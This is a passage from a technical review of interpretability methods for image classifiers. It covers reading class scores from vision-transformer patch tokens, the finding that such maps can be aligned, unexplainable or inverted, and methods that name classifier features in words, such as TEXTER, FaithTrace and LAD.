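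In ViT-B/32, 96% of photographs had at least one patch token that ranked the correct class first, although the network classified only 82% correctly. Vilas and colleagues conclude that even misclassified photographs keep some information about the correct class. This is plausible, but the patch figure would tend to be higher anyway, because only one of the 49 patches has to rank the correct class first.

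The correct class rose through the ranking from block to block in all seven networks. It rose earlier in patches that show the object than in patches that show its surroundings. By the last block of ViT-B/32, however, the two kinds of patch had become similar, with the correct class ranked first in 72% of object patches and 56% of context patches.

Vilas and colleagues then changed ViT-B/32 to find out where this information comes from. When they stopped patches from attending to one another, the share of patches whose top-scoring class was correct fell from 61% to 0.12%, about the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. When they instead stopped the patches from attending to the class token, the share didn't change. The patches' class scores therefore come from information exchanged between patches.

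Removing the surroundings from the input reduced the share of object patches that ranked the correct class first from 72% to 45%. Removing the object reduced the share for context patches from 56% to 39%, so more than a third of them still ranked the correct class first without the object in the picture. The network has evidently learned which surroundings go with which class. A high score for "zebra" on a patch of grass may therefore mean that the patch contains information from the zebra, or that the network associates such grass with zebras.

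In the last block, a patch token's location may have very little to do with which part of the picture it describes. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, had already applied the unchanged head of a ViT-B/16 to single patch positions after the last block. A single position classified 75.8% of ImageNet validation pictures correctly on average, and the best position 80.2%, compared with 84.2% for the class token. If a corner token can be used to classify the picture almost as well as the class token, it must contain information about the whole picture. Ghiasi and colleagues liken the last block to average pooling and find that earlier blocks keep information at its original position.

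### What attention and the MLPs contribute

Class readout also works on the attention layer and MLP within each block. Vilas and colleagues applied the head to the output of each and counted the tokens for which the correct class scored higher in the output than in the input. Attention layers raised the score more often than chance in at least some blocks of every network. In most networks, MLPs did so only around the second-to-last block.

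An MLP multiplies a token by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \mathrm{GELU}(x\,W_{\text{in}})\,W_{\text{out}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{in}}$ acts as a pattern detector, and the matching row of $W_{\text{out}}$ is the vector that the MLP adds when the pattern is present. These rows have the same dimension as the tokens, so the head can turn them into class scores without an input image. In the 11th block of ViT-B/32, one row scores highest for racket, tennis ball, ping-pong ball, volleyball and croquet ball. Another scores highest for four kinds of spider or harvestman and the spider web. Some rows group less similar classes, such as one in ViT-B/16 that combines guinea pig, beaver, hare and hamster with catamaran.

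The rows of late MLPs match individual classes more closely than those of attention layers do, but attention layers promote the correct class in more tokens. In every network except the one that averages its patches, the most active detectors in the second-to-last MLP favoured the correct class more often in correctly classified pictures than in misclassified ones. This links the readout to the network's performance, but only as a correlation.

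### Testing the maps by removing patches

Vilas and colleagues explain individual predictions with a gradient rather than the patch scores. They apply the head to the class token at each block and calculate how much the loss for the chosen class would fall if the token's attention to a given patch increased slightly. Summing the results over all blocks gives one heatmap per class. For a photograph of an impala that ViT-B/32 labelled "ibex", they could make one map for each animal.

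They then removed patches in the order given by these maps and averaged the network's accuracy over all the steps. They compared the result with that of an established method that tracks relevance through the attention layers.

| Order of removal | Better result | Vilas and colleagues | Established method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least important first | Higher | 83.6% | 84.5% |
| Most important first | Lower | 41.3% | 39.3% |

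The new maps do slightly worse in both tests but far better than a random order. ViT-B/32 kept or even improved its accuracy after losing up to 60% of its patches, starting with those ranked lowest in its map. These results support the gradient maps, but they don't show whether the patches with the highest class scores matter most to the prediction, as people usually assume when they read a patch map.

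Vilas and colleagues also compared their method with linear probes, which they trained separately for every patch position and layer. In some layers, the probes identified the class more accurately than the network's head, but their scores didn't predict which patches the network needed. A new classifier can use information that the original head doesn't use, which is a good reason to prefer the original head.

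### Following the prediction through the layers

One can also apply the head to the class token alone and follow the prediction from block to block. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* to find out what changes when a ViT-B/16 learns to cope with blurred or noisy pictures. They fine-tuned a separate copy on 10,000 pictures for each of three strengths of ordinary blur and three of random noise. They call this training adversarial, although the blur and noise were not designed to fool the network.

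On new blurred pictures, accuracy rose from 64.9% for the original network to 75.3% for the copy trained on the strongest blur. All the copies gave the correct class about the same probability in the first blocks, but those trained on the strongest corruption began to give it a higher probability in the middle or late blocks. The correct class also became the top-ranked class in an earlier block than in the original network, and this shift was larger for blur than for noise. Training on blur made almost no difference to accuracy on noisy pictures, and vice versa.

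Gao and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned networks recognise the right class at an earlier block. But fine-tuning presumably changed the head as well as the blocks, and the readout depends on both. The original network could have had the same information at the same block, in a form that its head couldn't decode. *PatchLens* similarly warns that, in language models, information used at a later layer may not appear among the top predictions at an earlier one. Applying each network's head to the other's class tokens would help separate the two explanations.

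The readout is also limited to the classes in the head. *Decoding Vision Transformers* describes the logit lens as easy to apply to these networks but limited in capturing the richness of visual representations. For example, a patch token that encodes "wet fur, seen from above" can appear only as a mixture of scores for classes such as otter, beaver and dog.

### Aligned, unexplainable and inverted maps

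Many researchers have assumed that the patches showing an object will score highest for its class. In *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, Joseph and Nanda (2024) presented a map of these scores for a dog as the "dogit lens" and called patch scores "an emergent segmentation map". In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) tested the assumption on 25 classifiers and 41 networks that learned to match pictures with captions.

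They used PartImageNet++, a collection of photographs with outlined objects. A patch counts as part of the object if more than half of its pixels lie inside the outline. For each photograph $I$, $S_{\text{obj}}$ is the average score of the object patches for the correct class, and $S_{\text{bg}}$ is the average score of all the other patches. The measure for a whole network is the share of photographs on which the object scores higher:

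$$\mathcal{A} = \frac{\text{number of photographs with } S_{\text{obj}} > S_{\text{bg}}}{\text{number of photographs}}$$

Schaffer and colleagues call a network aligned if $\mathcal{A}$ is at least 66.7%, inverted if it is below 33.3%, and unexplainable in between. The measure records only which side is higher, so a tiny difference counts as much as a large one.

They usually read the second-to-last layer. In most classifiers, the class token attends to the patch tokens from this layer, but those from the last layer don't affect the output. For DINOv2, they read the last layer, because the classification head also receives the average of the final patch tokens. The caption-matching networks have no class weights, so the score is the cosine similarity between the patch token, projected into the space shared with text, and the embedding of the text "a photo of a" followed by the class name.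 The table shows a selection of the results.

| Network | Accuracy | $\mathcal{A}$, second-to-last layer | $\mathcal{A}$, last layer | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 91.2% | 98.4% | 93.8% | Aligned |
| ViT-L/16 | 93.2% | 97.8% | 98.2% | Aligned |
| DeiT-B/16 | 95.6% | 92.2% | 95.1% | Aligned |
| ViT-Ti/16 | 82.2% | 70.5% | 70.5% | Aligned |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 92.6% | – | 63.5% | Unexplainable |
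| DINOv2-L/14 with registers | 93.2% | – | 41.1% | Unexplainable |
| ViT-B/16, sharpness-aware | 92.4% | 6.4% | 11.2% | Inverted |
| DeiT-Ti/16 | 78.9% | 4.1% | 4.5% | Inverted |
| DeiT-S/16 | 90.6% | 1.4% | 2.2% | Inverted |
| SigLIP-B/32 | – | 22.5% | 14.6% | Inverted |
| CLIP-B/16 | – | 2.0% | 14.3% | Inverted |

Of the 25 classifiers, 19 were aligned, two were unexplainable and four were inverted. Vilas and colleagues mostly studied kinds of networks that turned out to be aligned, which may be why their results looked so encouraging.

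A model's accuracy does not indicate whether it is aligned or inverted. ViT-B/16 is aligned after ordinary training and inverted after sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method for finding weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. The inverted version is more accurate. DeiT, another family of vision transformers, is aligned in its base size and inverted in its small and tiny sizes. A user who saw the patch map of DeiT-S/16 would probably conclude that the model recognises animals by their surroundings.

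Vector length could have caused the inversion, because a longer token makes a negative score more negative without pointing in a different direction. Schaffer and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with cosine similarity, which ignores length. For DeiT-S/16, the object's tokens still pointed away from the correct class, with an average similarity of −0.23, compared with −0.02 for background patches, and $\mathcal{A}$ was 1.3%.

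All 41 caption-matching networks were inverted. The researchers suspected that the cause might be the usual training loss for such networks, which compares each picture with every caption in a batch. They therefore trained a network (SigLIP-B/32 in the table) with a loss that judges each picture-caption pair separately, but it was inverted too. Larger size didn't help either. Across 29 networks from one study of scaling, $\mathcal{A}$ ranged from 2.0% to 13.8%, and it tended to fall with more data and longer training. Earlier researchers had noticed the inversion in CLIP and treated it as a fault to repair.

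A single number for a network can also hide differences between classes and layers. In the last layer of DINOv2-L/14, maps for objects other than animals are aligned, while maps for animals are closer to unexplainable. One layer earlier, the animal maps are inverted and the others are unexplainable. In ViT-B/16, the maps are unexplainable in the early layers and become aligned with depth. In CLIP, they become inverted with depth in the same way.

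### How background patches come to resemble the whole picture

An inverted map might be correct if the classifier relied on the background. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) tested a similar idea in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*. They scored each patch in a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet by the cosine similarity between its token and the class token. Most of the highest-scoring patches were in the background. The top patch fell inside the object's bounding box in only 42.7% of pictures, compared with 68.4% for a ResNet.

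They then covered patches in the input. Covering more than half of the patches, starting with the highest scores, didn't reduce accuracy and sometimes raised it slightly. Covering 70% of them, starting with the lowest scores, reduced it by up to 60%. The patches most similar to the class token were therefore the ones the network needed least. Shi and colleagues suggest that, during training, information about the object spreads into the many background patches, which the network then uses as storage.

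This is compatible with the 98.4% for ViT-B/16 in the table. The class token contains more than the evidence for one class, so a patch can resemble the token without scoring high for the correct label. Also, Shi and colleagues looked at the highest-scoring patches, whereas $\mathcal{A}$ compares averages.

Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, traced one route by which such information reaches the background. In DINOv2-L/14, they selected background patches that received more of the class token's attention in the last layer than any object patch did. These patches began attending strongly to the class token around block 13, and the share of their attention on it peaked at 40% in block 15. Their vectors became unusually long only from about block 17, and the class token began attending strongly to them around blocks 18 to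 20.

Ma and colleagues tested whether the first step causes the others by limiting how much any patch could attend to the class token. Blocking that attention completely reduced the average length of the unusual vectors from 523 to 124, and their share of the class token's attention from 28.6% to 11.5%. In the ViT-B/32 that Vilas and colleagues studied, blocking the same attention made no difference to the patches' class scores, so it may matter only in some networks. Ma and colleagues didn't measure class scores, so their result doesn't explain why a network like DeiT-S/16 is inverted.

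### Training the same network into different regimes

Schaffer and colleagues looked for causes by training small transformers on artificial pictures whose backgrounds they controlled. Each picture was 20×20 pixels of random noise with an 8×8 object at a random position. The object's pattern depended on its class, with some random variation, while the noise was independent of the class. The networks had 12 layers and divided each picture into a 10×10 grid of patches. The researchers trained 198 classifiers and 243 caption-matching networks, of which 11 failed to learn the task.

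The regime depended most on how strongly the object varied compared with the background noise.

| Variation of the object compared with the background | Classifiers | Caption-matching networks |
|---|---|---|
| Much weaker | Mostly aligned | Mostly inverted |
| About equal | Mostly unexplainable | Mostly aligned |
| Much stronger | Mostly inverted | Mostly inverted |

Networks trained on the same task performed about equally well whatever their regime. When the object was much weaker or much stronger than the background, almost all the classifiers reached nearly 100% accuracy.

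In the inverted networks, background patches scored higher for the correct class than the object did. The artificial background contains no information about the class, so these higher scores can't mean that the classifier uses the background as evidence.

The data don't fully determine the regime. Schaffer and colleagues trained each configuration three times from different random starting weights. In one caption-matching configuration, each run ended in a different one of the three regimes. In one classifier configuration, some runs were aligned for some classes and inverted for others, much like DINOv2-L/14. Retraining a network with the same recipe may therefore change what its patch maps mean.

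### One classifier, opposite maps

Schaffer and colleagues also proved that even the best possible classifier can have inverted maps. In their toy example, a picture is a row of numbers. One number comes from an object and depends on the object's class, and the others are random background. For each class $i$ and position $n$, let $q_{i,n}$ be the evidence for the class at that position. It is proportional to the probability of the number there if it came from an object of class $i$, divided by its probability if it came from background. The best possible classifier adds up the evidence over all positions, $v_i = \sum_n q_{i,n}$, and gives class $i$ the logit $\log v_i + \beta_i$, where $\beta_i$ is a constant for the class.

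A transformer with a single attention layer can calculate this exactly:

1. Each patch token stores its own evidence $q_{i,n}$ for every class. The class token starts with none.
2. The attention layer adds $\alpha v_i$ to every token, where $\alpha$ is a number set by the layer's weights.
3. The class token now holds $\alpha v_i$. The head divides by $\alpha$, takes the logarithm and adds $\beta_i$, which gives the best possible logit.

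The division removes $\alpha$ from the output. But a patch token holds $q_{i,n} + \alpha v_i$, because it still has its own evidence, and the same head turns this into

$$s_i(n) = \log\!\Big(v_i + \frac{q_{i,n}}{\alpha}\Big) + \beta_i$$

Here $\alpha$ remains. A patch with more evidence for the class gets a higher score if $\alpha$ is positive and a lower score if it is negative.

Suppose a picture has three patches and the first shows a dog. The evidence for "dog" is 4, 1 and 1, which adds up to 6. The evidence for "cat" is 1/6, 2/3 and 2/3, which adds up to 1.5. With both constants $\beta_i$ at zero, the logits are $\log 6 = 1.79$ for dog and $\log 1.5 = 0.41$ for cat, so the probability of dog is $6/7.5$, or 80%.

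With $\alpha = 1$, the dog entry is $4 + 6 = 10$ for the first patch and $1 + 6 = 7$ for each background patch. The head takes the logarithms, 2.30 and 1.95, so the dog scores higher than the background. With $\alpha = -1$, the entries are $4 - 6 = -2$ and $1 - 6 = -5$. The head divides them by −1 and takes the logarithms of 2 and 5, which are 0.69 and 1.61, so the background scores higher than the dog.

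| $\alpha$ | Dog logit | Cat logit | Dog score, object patch | Dog score, each background patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.79 | 0.41 | 2.30 | 1.95 |
| −1 | 1.79 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 1.61 |
| −2 | 1.79 | 0.41 | 1.39 | 1.70 |
| 100 | 1.79 | 0.41 | 1.80 | 1.79 |

When $\alpha$ is negative, the network passes the total evidence to the class token with its sign reversed, and the head reverses it back. The head also reverses the evidence that a patch already holds, but that evidence was not reversed earlier, so it ends up counting against the class. When $\alpha$ is very large, the shared total far outweighs what each patch holds by itself, and the map becomes flat.

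The theorem covers all positive values of $\alpha$ and all values of −1 or below. Between −1 and 0, the head might have to take the logarithm of a negative number. The aligned and inverted results hold on average over pictures, because random background can occasionally look more like the object than the object does. They also require the class to differ from the background. Replacing the logarithmic head with an ordinary linear one leaves the predicted classes and the three regimes unchanged, but the probabilities are no longer exact.

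All these networks give the same logits for every input, so the loss can't determine which one training produces, and no test based only on the outputs can tell them apart. Covering parts of the input and measuring the change in the logits is one such test. It would correctly show that the dog's patch matters in every row of the table, but the patch map would match that result only when $\alpha$ is positive.

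The toy network is much simpler than a real one. It needs at least one more number per token than there are classes, whereas ViT-B/16 has 768 numbers for 1,000 classes. It also reads patch tokens that have no influence on the output, but this probably doesn't determine the regime, because every real network in the table that was measured at both layers was in the same regime at each. The theorem shows that inversion doesn't reduce accuracy, but it can't be used to predict which regime a given network will reach.

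### Checking a map before using it

Class readout remains useful where its alignment has been checked for the specific network, layer and class. The check requires only images with outlined objects and one forward pass per image. Checking the average alignment over all classes is not enough, as the results for animals in DINOv2-L/14 show.

Even a strongly inverted map contains information about where the object is. Reversing the sign of every DeiT-S/16 score would make the object score higher in nearly 99% of the test photographs. But this correction depends on the same check. It would also help little with an unexplainable network, where either sign gives the wrong order in at least a third of the photographs.

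Subtracting the scores of a rival class, which removes whatever all classes share in a CAM, doesn't solve the problem. In the toy example with $\alpha = 1$, the dog score minus the cat score is 1.79 on the object patch and 1.17 on the others. With $\alpha = -1$, the difference is 0.41 on the object patch and 1.79 on the others, so the map is still inverted.

A high $\mathcal{A}$ also doesn't show that the maps separate classes, because Schaffer and colleagues score only the correct class of each photograph. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, both animals might score higher than the background for "cat". A test of this would need pictures with two outlined objects, where each object should score higher than the other for its own class. Even if a map passes, it takes an intervention to establish whether the prediction depends on the patches the map highlights, because context patches can score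 highest for a class that the picture doesn't show.

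## Describing class-relevant features in words

Class scores describe a patch only in terms of the classifier's own labels. To name a feature such as a striped tail, a method has to connect the classifier's activations to a larger vocabulary. Most recent methods do this with CLIP, a network that maps images and matching captions to nearby points in a shared space.

### Text for the whole picture

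Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, showed that a simple linear map can connect an ordinary classifier to this space. They passed the same ImageNet photographs through the classifier's encoder $g$ and CLIP's image encoder $E$, and fitted a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ to predict one set of activations from the other:

$$\min_{W,b}\ \sum_x \lVert W g(x) + b - E(x)\rVert^2$$

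The fitted map, called an aligner, lets one compare the activations of any photograph with CLIP's embedding of any phrase, even though the classifier was trained without text. On a dataset with labelled attributes, a photograph with a given attribute scored higher than one without it about 80% of the time.

The Text-To-Concept method describes everything the activations contain. For a photograph that a classifier labelled "cat", the best phrase was "cushions". The cushions were in the picture but may not have affected the label. The method also gives the same phrases whichever class the user asks about.

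### TEXTER

*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) introduced TEXTER to fix this. TEXTER selects the neurons that contribute to the chosen class before it translates anything into words. For the same cat, it returns "whisker spots".

1. TEXTER scores each neuron by integrated gradients, which add up the neuron's effect on the logit as all the activations $z$ grow from zero to their actual values in 100 steps:

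$$s^c_j = z_j\cdot\frac{1}{100}\sum_{m=1}^{100}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial z_j}\Big(\frac{m}{100}\,z\Big)$$

2. It keeps the six neurons with the highest scores and searches for an image that maximises the sum of their activations. To keep this concept image natural-looking, the search fixes how much coarse and fine detail the image contains and changes only how that detail is arranged.
3. The classifier and the aligner turn six random crops of the concept image into points in CLIP's space.
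4. TEXTER compares these points with a bank of 130 phrases and returns the closest ones, usually three. GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model, supplies 100 phrases from the class name alone. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, supplies the other 30 after receiving the photograph and the class name.

With a linear head, the score in the first step is $w^c_j z_j$. In the cat and dog example from the first section, the muzzle channel scores 4 for dog and the ear channel scores 3 for cat, so the two classes get different concept images. But the grass channel scores 10 for both, so TEXTER would rank it first for either animal.

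The photograph affects the concept image only by determining which six neurons are used. The image shows what excites those neurons most, which may differ from what excited them in this photograph. For example, if a neuron that responds most strongly to whisker spots had responded to a pattern on the cushion, the text could still be "whisker spots".

In one of the paper's examples, a network labelled a photograph of a water snake "stick insect". For "stick insect", TEXTER returned "slender antennae" and "slender body segments", and for "water snake" it returned "slithering through vegetation" and "venomous look". Yamauchi and colleagues conclude that the network mistook twig-like fragments in the background for an insect's limbs. That is plausible, but a person has to look at the photograph to reach this conclusion, because none of the phrases refers to twigs or to a location.

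### How well the concept images and phrases hold up

Yamauchi and colleagues first checked whether the classifier gives a concept image the same label as the original photograph. They tested five networks, two of them pretrained with DINO, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs from 200 classes. They made one set of concept images from ordinary neurons and another from the features of a sparse autoencoder.

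| Network | Same label, ordinary neurons | Same label, sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 92% | 80% |
| ResNet-50 | 92% | 83% |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 79% | 48% |
| ViT | 11% | 99% |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 8% | 89% |

The method needs the sparse features for transformers but works better without them for CNNs. Yamauchi and colleagues attribute this to transformers mixing many features in each neuron. A matching label is weak evidence, though, because the search strengthens exactly the features that raise the class's logit. For the ViT, the labels agreed 99% of the time, but the full logit vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.44.

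They then tested the phrases using CLIP's similarity score, among other measures. The table shows the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where a higher score means a closer match. The random method picks three phrases from the bank.

| Phrases compared with | Random | Text-To-Concept | TEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEXTER's concept image | 0.231 | 0.231 | 0.238 |
| Original photograph | 0.308 | 0.317 | 0.311 |

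With all five networks, each method wins when the comparison uses the picture from which it retrieved its phrases. The scores therefore can't show which method explains the classifier better. Yamauchi and colleagues also acknowledge that such measures don't test whether the classifier used the evidence a phrase describes.

In a further test, a segmentation network marked the region that fits each phrase, and the researchers inserted that region into a blank image or deleted it from the photograph. TEXTER did best on all five networks in both versions. For DINO ResNet-50, the average class score during insertion was 0.549 with TEXTER's phrases, 0.508 with random ones and 0.498 with Text-To-Concept's. For the ordinary ResNet-50, the gap between TEXTER and random phrases was only 0.008.

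These photographs often contained several objects, and the bank combined the phrases for every class the network had predicted. A method could therefore do better just by choosing phrases about the right object. In a photograph of a person near a car, "hair" does better than "sedan shape" whether or not the network relies on hair. Masks also can't distinguish between phrases that describe the same area, such as "cat body" and "striped pattern".

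### Scoring a phrase by its effect on the logit

*Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (May 2026), by the same three researchers, drops the concept image. Its method, FaithTrace, uses the same aligner and the same kind of phrase bank but ranks phrases by their effect on the class logit. For a photograph of a brambling, a finch, FaithTrace gave "orange mottled plumage", while TEXTER and Text-To-Concept gave phrases such as "birdseed" and "feeding on ground", which fit many birds.

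FaithTrace first finds the direction in the classifier's feature space that would most quickly make the picture more similar to a phrase $t$. If $a = Wz+b$ is the aligned picture, $\hat a$ is the same vector scaled to length 1, $\hat e_t$ is the phrase's embedding at length 1, and $s = \hat a\cdot\hat e_t$ is their similarity, this direction is

$$v_t = \frac{W^\top(\hat e_t - s\,\hat a)}{\lVert a\rVert}$$

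The phrase's influence on class $c$ is the rate at which the logit changes along that direction:

$$I_c(t) = \nabla f_c(z)\cdot\frac{v_t}{\lVert v_t\rVert}$$

With a linear head, the gradient $\nabla f_c$ is just the weight vector $w^c$.

In the cat and dog photograph, the pooled features are 1 for ears and 2 for muzzle, and the weights are (3, −1) for cat and (−1, 2) for dog. Suppose the aligner leaves the features unchanged, and the embeddings are (1, 0) for "pointed ears" and (0, 1) for "long muzzle". The picture's features scaled to length 1 are (0.45, 0.89), so their similarity to "long muzzle" is 0.89. Subtracting 0.89 × (0.45, 0.89) from (0, 1) leaves (−0.4, 0.2), which becomes (−0.89, 0.45) when scaled to length 1. The influence of "long muzzle" on dog is therefore −1 × −0.89 + 2 × 0.45, or about 1.79.

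| Phrase | Similarity to the picture | Direction | Influence on cat | Influence on dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed ears | 0.45 | (0.89, −0.45) | 3.13 | −1.79 |
| Long muzzle | 0.89 | (−0.89, 0.45) | −3.13 | 1.79 |

Text-To-Concept would return "long muzzle" for both classes because it uses only the similarity. FaithTrace returns "pointed ears" for cat and "long muzzle" for dog.

The influence measures how the prediction would change if the picture became more like the phrase, not how much the feature contributed to the prediction. A photograph with the same ears but no muzzle, with features (1, 0), would give "long muzzle" an influence of 2 on dog, higher than in the photograph that shows a muzzle. Most phrases in the bank come from the class name alone, so FaithTrace can select one that describes nothing in the picture.

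Evidence shared by both classes is a problem here too. Suppose we bring back the grass channel and add the phrase "green grass", which points along it. Its influence is 3.43 on cat and 2.83 on dog, more than that of either animal phrase. The influence of "long muzzle" on dog falls to −1.19, because making the picture more like a muzzle also makes it less like grass. Ranking phrases by their effect on dog's logit minus cat's puts "long muzzle" first again, at 3.43, with "green grass" at −0.60.

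### FaithTrace's results and its own yardstick

Yamauchi and colleagues also used the influence score to evaluate the methods. For 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the table shows how often the top phrase had a negative influence, meaning that moving towards it would lower the logit of the predicted class.

| Network | Random | Text-To-Concept | TEXTER | FaithTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.0% | 43.8% | 30.9% | 3.7% |
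| ResNet-50 | 85.5% | 39.0% | 25.4% | 3.6% |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 35.4% | 29.9% | 2.3% |
| ViT | 62.1% | 42.1% | 27.4% | 0.7% |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 78.7% | 48.7% | 62.5% | 4.2% |

FaithTrace picks the phrase with the highest influence in the bank, so another method that uses the same bank can at best tie with it in this comparison. It still failed for 3.6% of the photographs with ResNet-50, where even the best of the 130 phrases had a negative influence. For those photographs, the bank contained no phrase that supported the prediction.

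The researchers also moved the features a finite distance, 1% to 32% of their length, along each phrase's direction and measured a confidence score based on the gap to the highest-scoring rival class. FaithTrace again did best with every network. This test is somewhat more independent because it accounts for a rival class, which FaithTrace's ranking doesn't. But it still uses FaithTrace's directions, so an error in them would affect both the explanation and its evaluation.

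TEXTER's results for DINO ViT-S/8 depended heavily on the test. Moving towards TEXTER's phrases lowered the network's confidence about as much as moving towards random phrases did. In the earlier test with masked regions, TEXTER's phrases did clearly better than random ones for the same network, though on different photographs.

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced TCAV, which uses the same kind of derivative and includes a control that would help here. TCAV learns a concept's direction from example pictures, such as photographs of stripes, and counts how many pictures of a class have a positive derivative along it. It repeats this with different sets of random pictures and accepts a concept only if a statistical test distinguishes the results from chance. FaithTrace replaces the example pictures with a phrase, which saves work, but it has no such test for individual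 phrases.

### Fixing the names before decomposing the activations

TEXTER and FaithTrace first find a feature or a direction, then look for words that fit it. Language-anchored decomposition (LAD), which Akash, Bhusal and colleagues introduced in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (July 2026), starts with the words instead.

For each class, a language model proposes 25 short phrases, such as "pointy ears" and "green eyes" for cats. To find out where each phrase applies, LAD draws a small red circle at each position of a grid, usually 7×7, and measures CLIP's similarity between the marked picture and the phrase. This gives one map per phrase. LAD then stacks the maps for many photographs into a matrix $S$, with a row for every position and a column for every phrase, and keeps it fixed. It learns only the matrix $V$, which holds one direction in the classifier's activation space per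 phrase:

$$\min_{V\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\lVert A - S V^\top\rVert^2$$

Here $A$ contains the frozen classifier's activations at the same positions. Suppose there is only one phrase and its map has the values 1 and 0.5 at two positions. A weight of 4 exactly reproduces a channel with activations 4 and 2. For a channel with activations 0 and 3, the best weight is 1.2, which fits poorly because it gives 1.2 and 0.6. A phrase's direction thus consists mainly of channels that are active where CLIP locates the phrase.

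For a new photograph, LAD keeps the same directions and calculates how much of each one best rebuilds the activations, without using CLIP again. A map labelled "pointy ears" shows where the classifier's activations contain the direction with that label, which may not be where the ears are.

Akash and colleagues tested LAD on 500 ImageNet classes with a ResNet-34. They measured how often the rebuilt activations gave the same label, how well the prediction recovered when they inserted the most important concepts first (insertion), and how much it worsened when they removed them (deletion). Higher is better on all three measures. To test the anchor, they replaced the fixed CLIP maps with numbers learned freely from the activations. ICE, CRAFT and FACE are earlier decomposition methods that produce unnamed concepts.

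| Method | Same label | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAD | 100% | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| LAD without the anchor | 100% | 0.942 | 0.507 |
| FACE | 99.8% | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| CRAFT | 97.6% | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| ICE | 99.7% | 0.907 | 0.545 |

Without the anchor, accuracy stayed the same, but the deletion score fell from 0.902 to 0.507. The fixed maps therefore lead to directions that the prediction depends on more. FACE, which fits its concepts to the classifier's outputs, has a higher deletion score without any names, so language is not the only way to find such directions.

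The scores also can't show whether the labels are right. Swapping "green eyes" and "pointy ears" after CLIP had made the maps would leave the matrices and all three scores unchanged. A better control would build the maps from phrases unrelated to the class.

Results on other images show how a direction's name can fail to describe the direction accurately. LAD had the highest deletion score on photographs of skin lesions, but it was only 0.418, compared with 0.954 on retinal photographs. The skin maps mostly marked the edge of the lesion and the surrounding skin rather than the interior, where much of the diagnostic evidence is.

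On a ViT-B/16, the rebuilt activations kept the label in 98% of cases, but the deletion score was 0.02. The class token still carried information from the original picture, so removing concepts from the patch tokens had little effect. The maps were also diffuse: the one for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head, and the one for "cold blooded" marked the rocks and water around a crocodile.

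### Limits of the vocabulary

All three methods can return only phrases from a prepared list, and the phrases that language models write for these lists are often poor. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) lists examples from published vocabularies for classifying birds, including "a Mohs hardness of 10", "a trackpad or mouse" and "loud, rasping voice". For a bee eater, Text-To-Concept and TEXTER both returned phrases about the bird's sound, such as "distinctive chirping sound", which no image classifier could have used.

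Asking for phrases class by class also builds common knowledge about each class into the list. In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), models that classify pictures through named concepts reached 79.3% accuracy with a general, predefined vocabulary and 76.4% with a generated one, using ViT-B/16 features. The paper attributes such differences to false associations in the generated lists. A general list may also expose shortcuts better. If a classifier recognises a disease by a scanner's mark, a list of the disease's symptoms has no phrase for the mark, and the method will return the nearest symptom instead.

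In *Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2025) use GPT-2, a small language model, to write whole sentences instead of relying on a list. They also object to aligning text with the classifier's features, because the classifier's output depends on the class weights as well. They instead train a small network to turn each class name into that class's weight vector, then apply the network to any text. The mapping is rough because the network has only 1,000 ImageNet classes to learn from. For a ResNet-50, the weights it predicted gave 33% accuracy on classes left out of training.

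Free-text explanations can mix features of the image with general descriptions of the class. When a classifier labelled a photograph of a leatherback turtle "volcano", the generated explanation mentioned "a bright red glow", fire and lava flows. The red light in the photograph could explain the first phrase and may well have caused the error, but fire and lava flows are features of volcanoes in general, not of this photograph.

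### What the alignment can import

*When are Lemons Purple?* (Yamada, Tang and colleagues, 2022) found that CLIP tends to treat a picture as a loose collection of concepts and to fill in missing ones by association. Given a picture of a lemon next to an eggplant, for example, it may match the lemon with "purple". *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses a related problem, in which CLIP detects concepts that aren't in the picture. Both faults can directly affect LAD, because CLIP's maps determine which name each direction gets.

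The aligner can add false links even if CLIP describes every photograph correctly. In one example, FaithTrace returned "wetland habitat" for a jay that a network had labelled "little blue heron". Most training pictures of little blue herons show wetlands, so Yamauchi and colleagues conclude that the network relied on the background.

But suppose the network has a feature that responds only to blue-grey plumage. In the aligner's training photographs, this feature is active mostly when water is also present, so the regression links it to CLIP's description of wetlands. Moving the features towards "wetland habitat" would then strengthen the plumage feature and raise the heron logit, even though the network doesn't use the water. Replacing the background of the jay photograph but not the bird would distinguish the two explanations.

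Research on TCAV has found similar problems with directions learned from pictures. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) shows that the direction that best separates pictures with a concept from those without it can differ considerably from the direction in which the concept changes the activations. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) adds that one concept's direction may be entangled with another's and may depend on where in the picture the concept appears. FaithTrace's directions carry the same risk because they are the directions that raise a similarity score fastest, and adding orange plumage to a real photograph might move the features quite differently.

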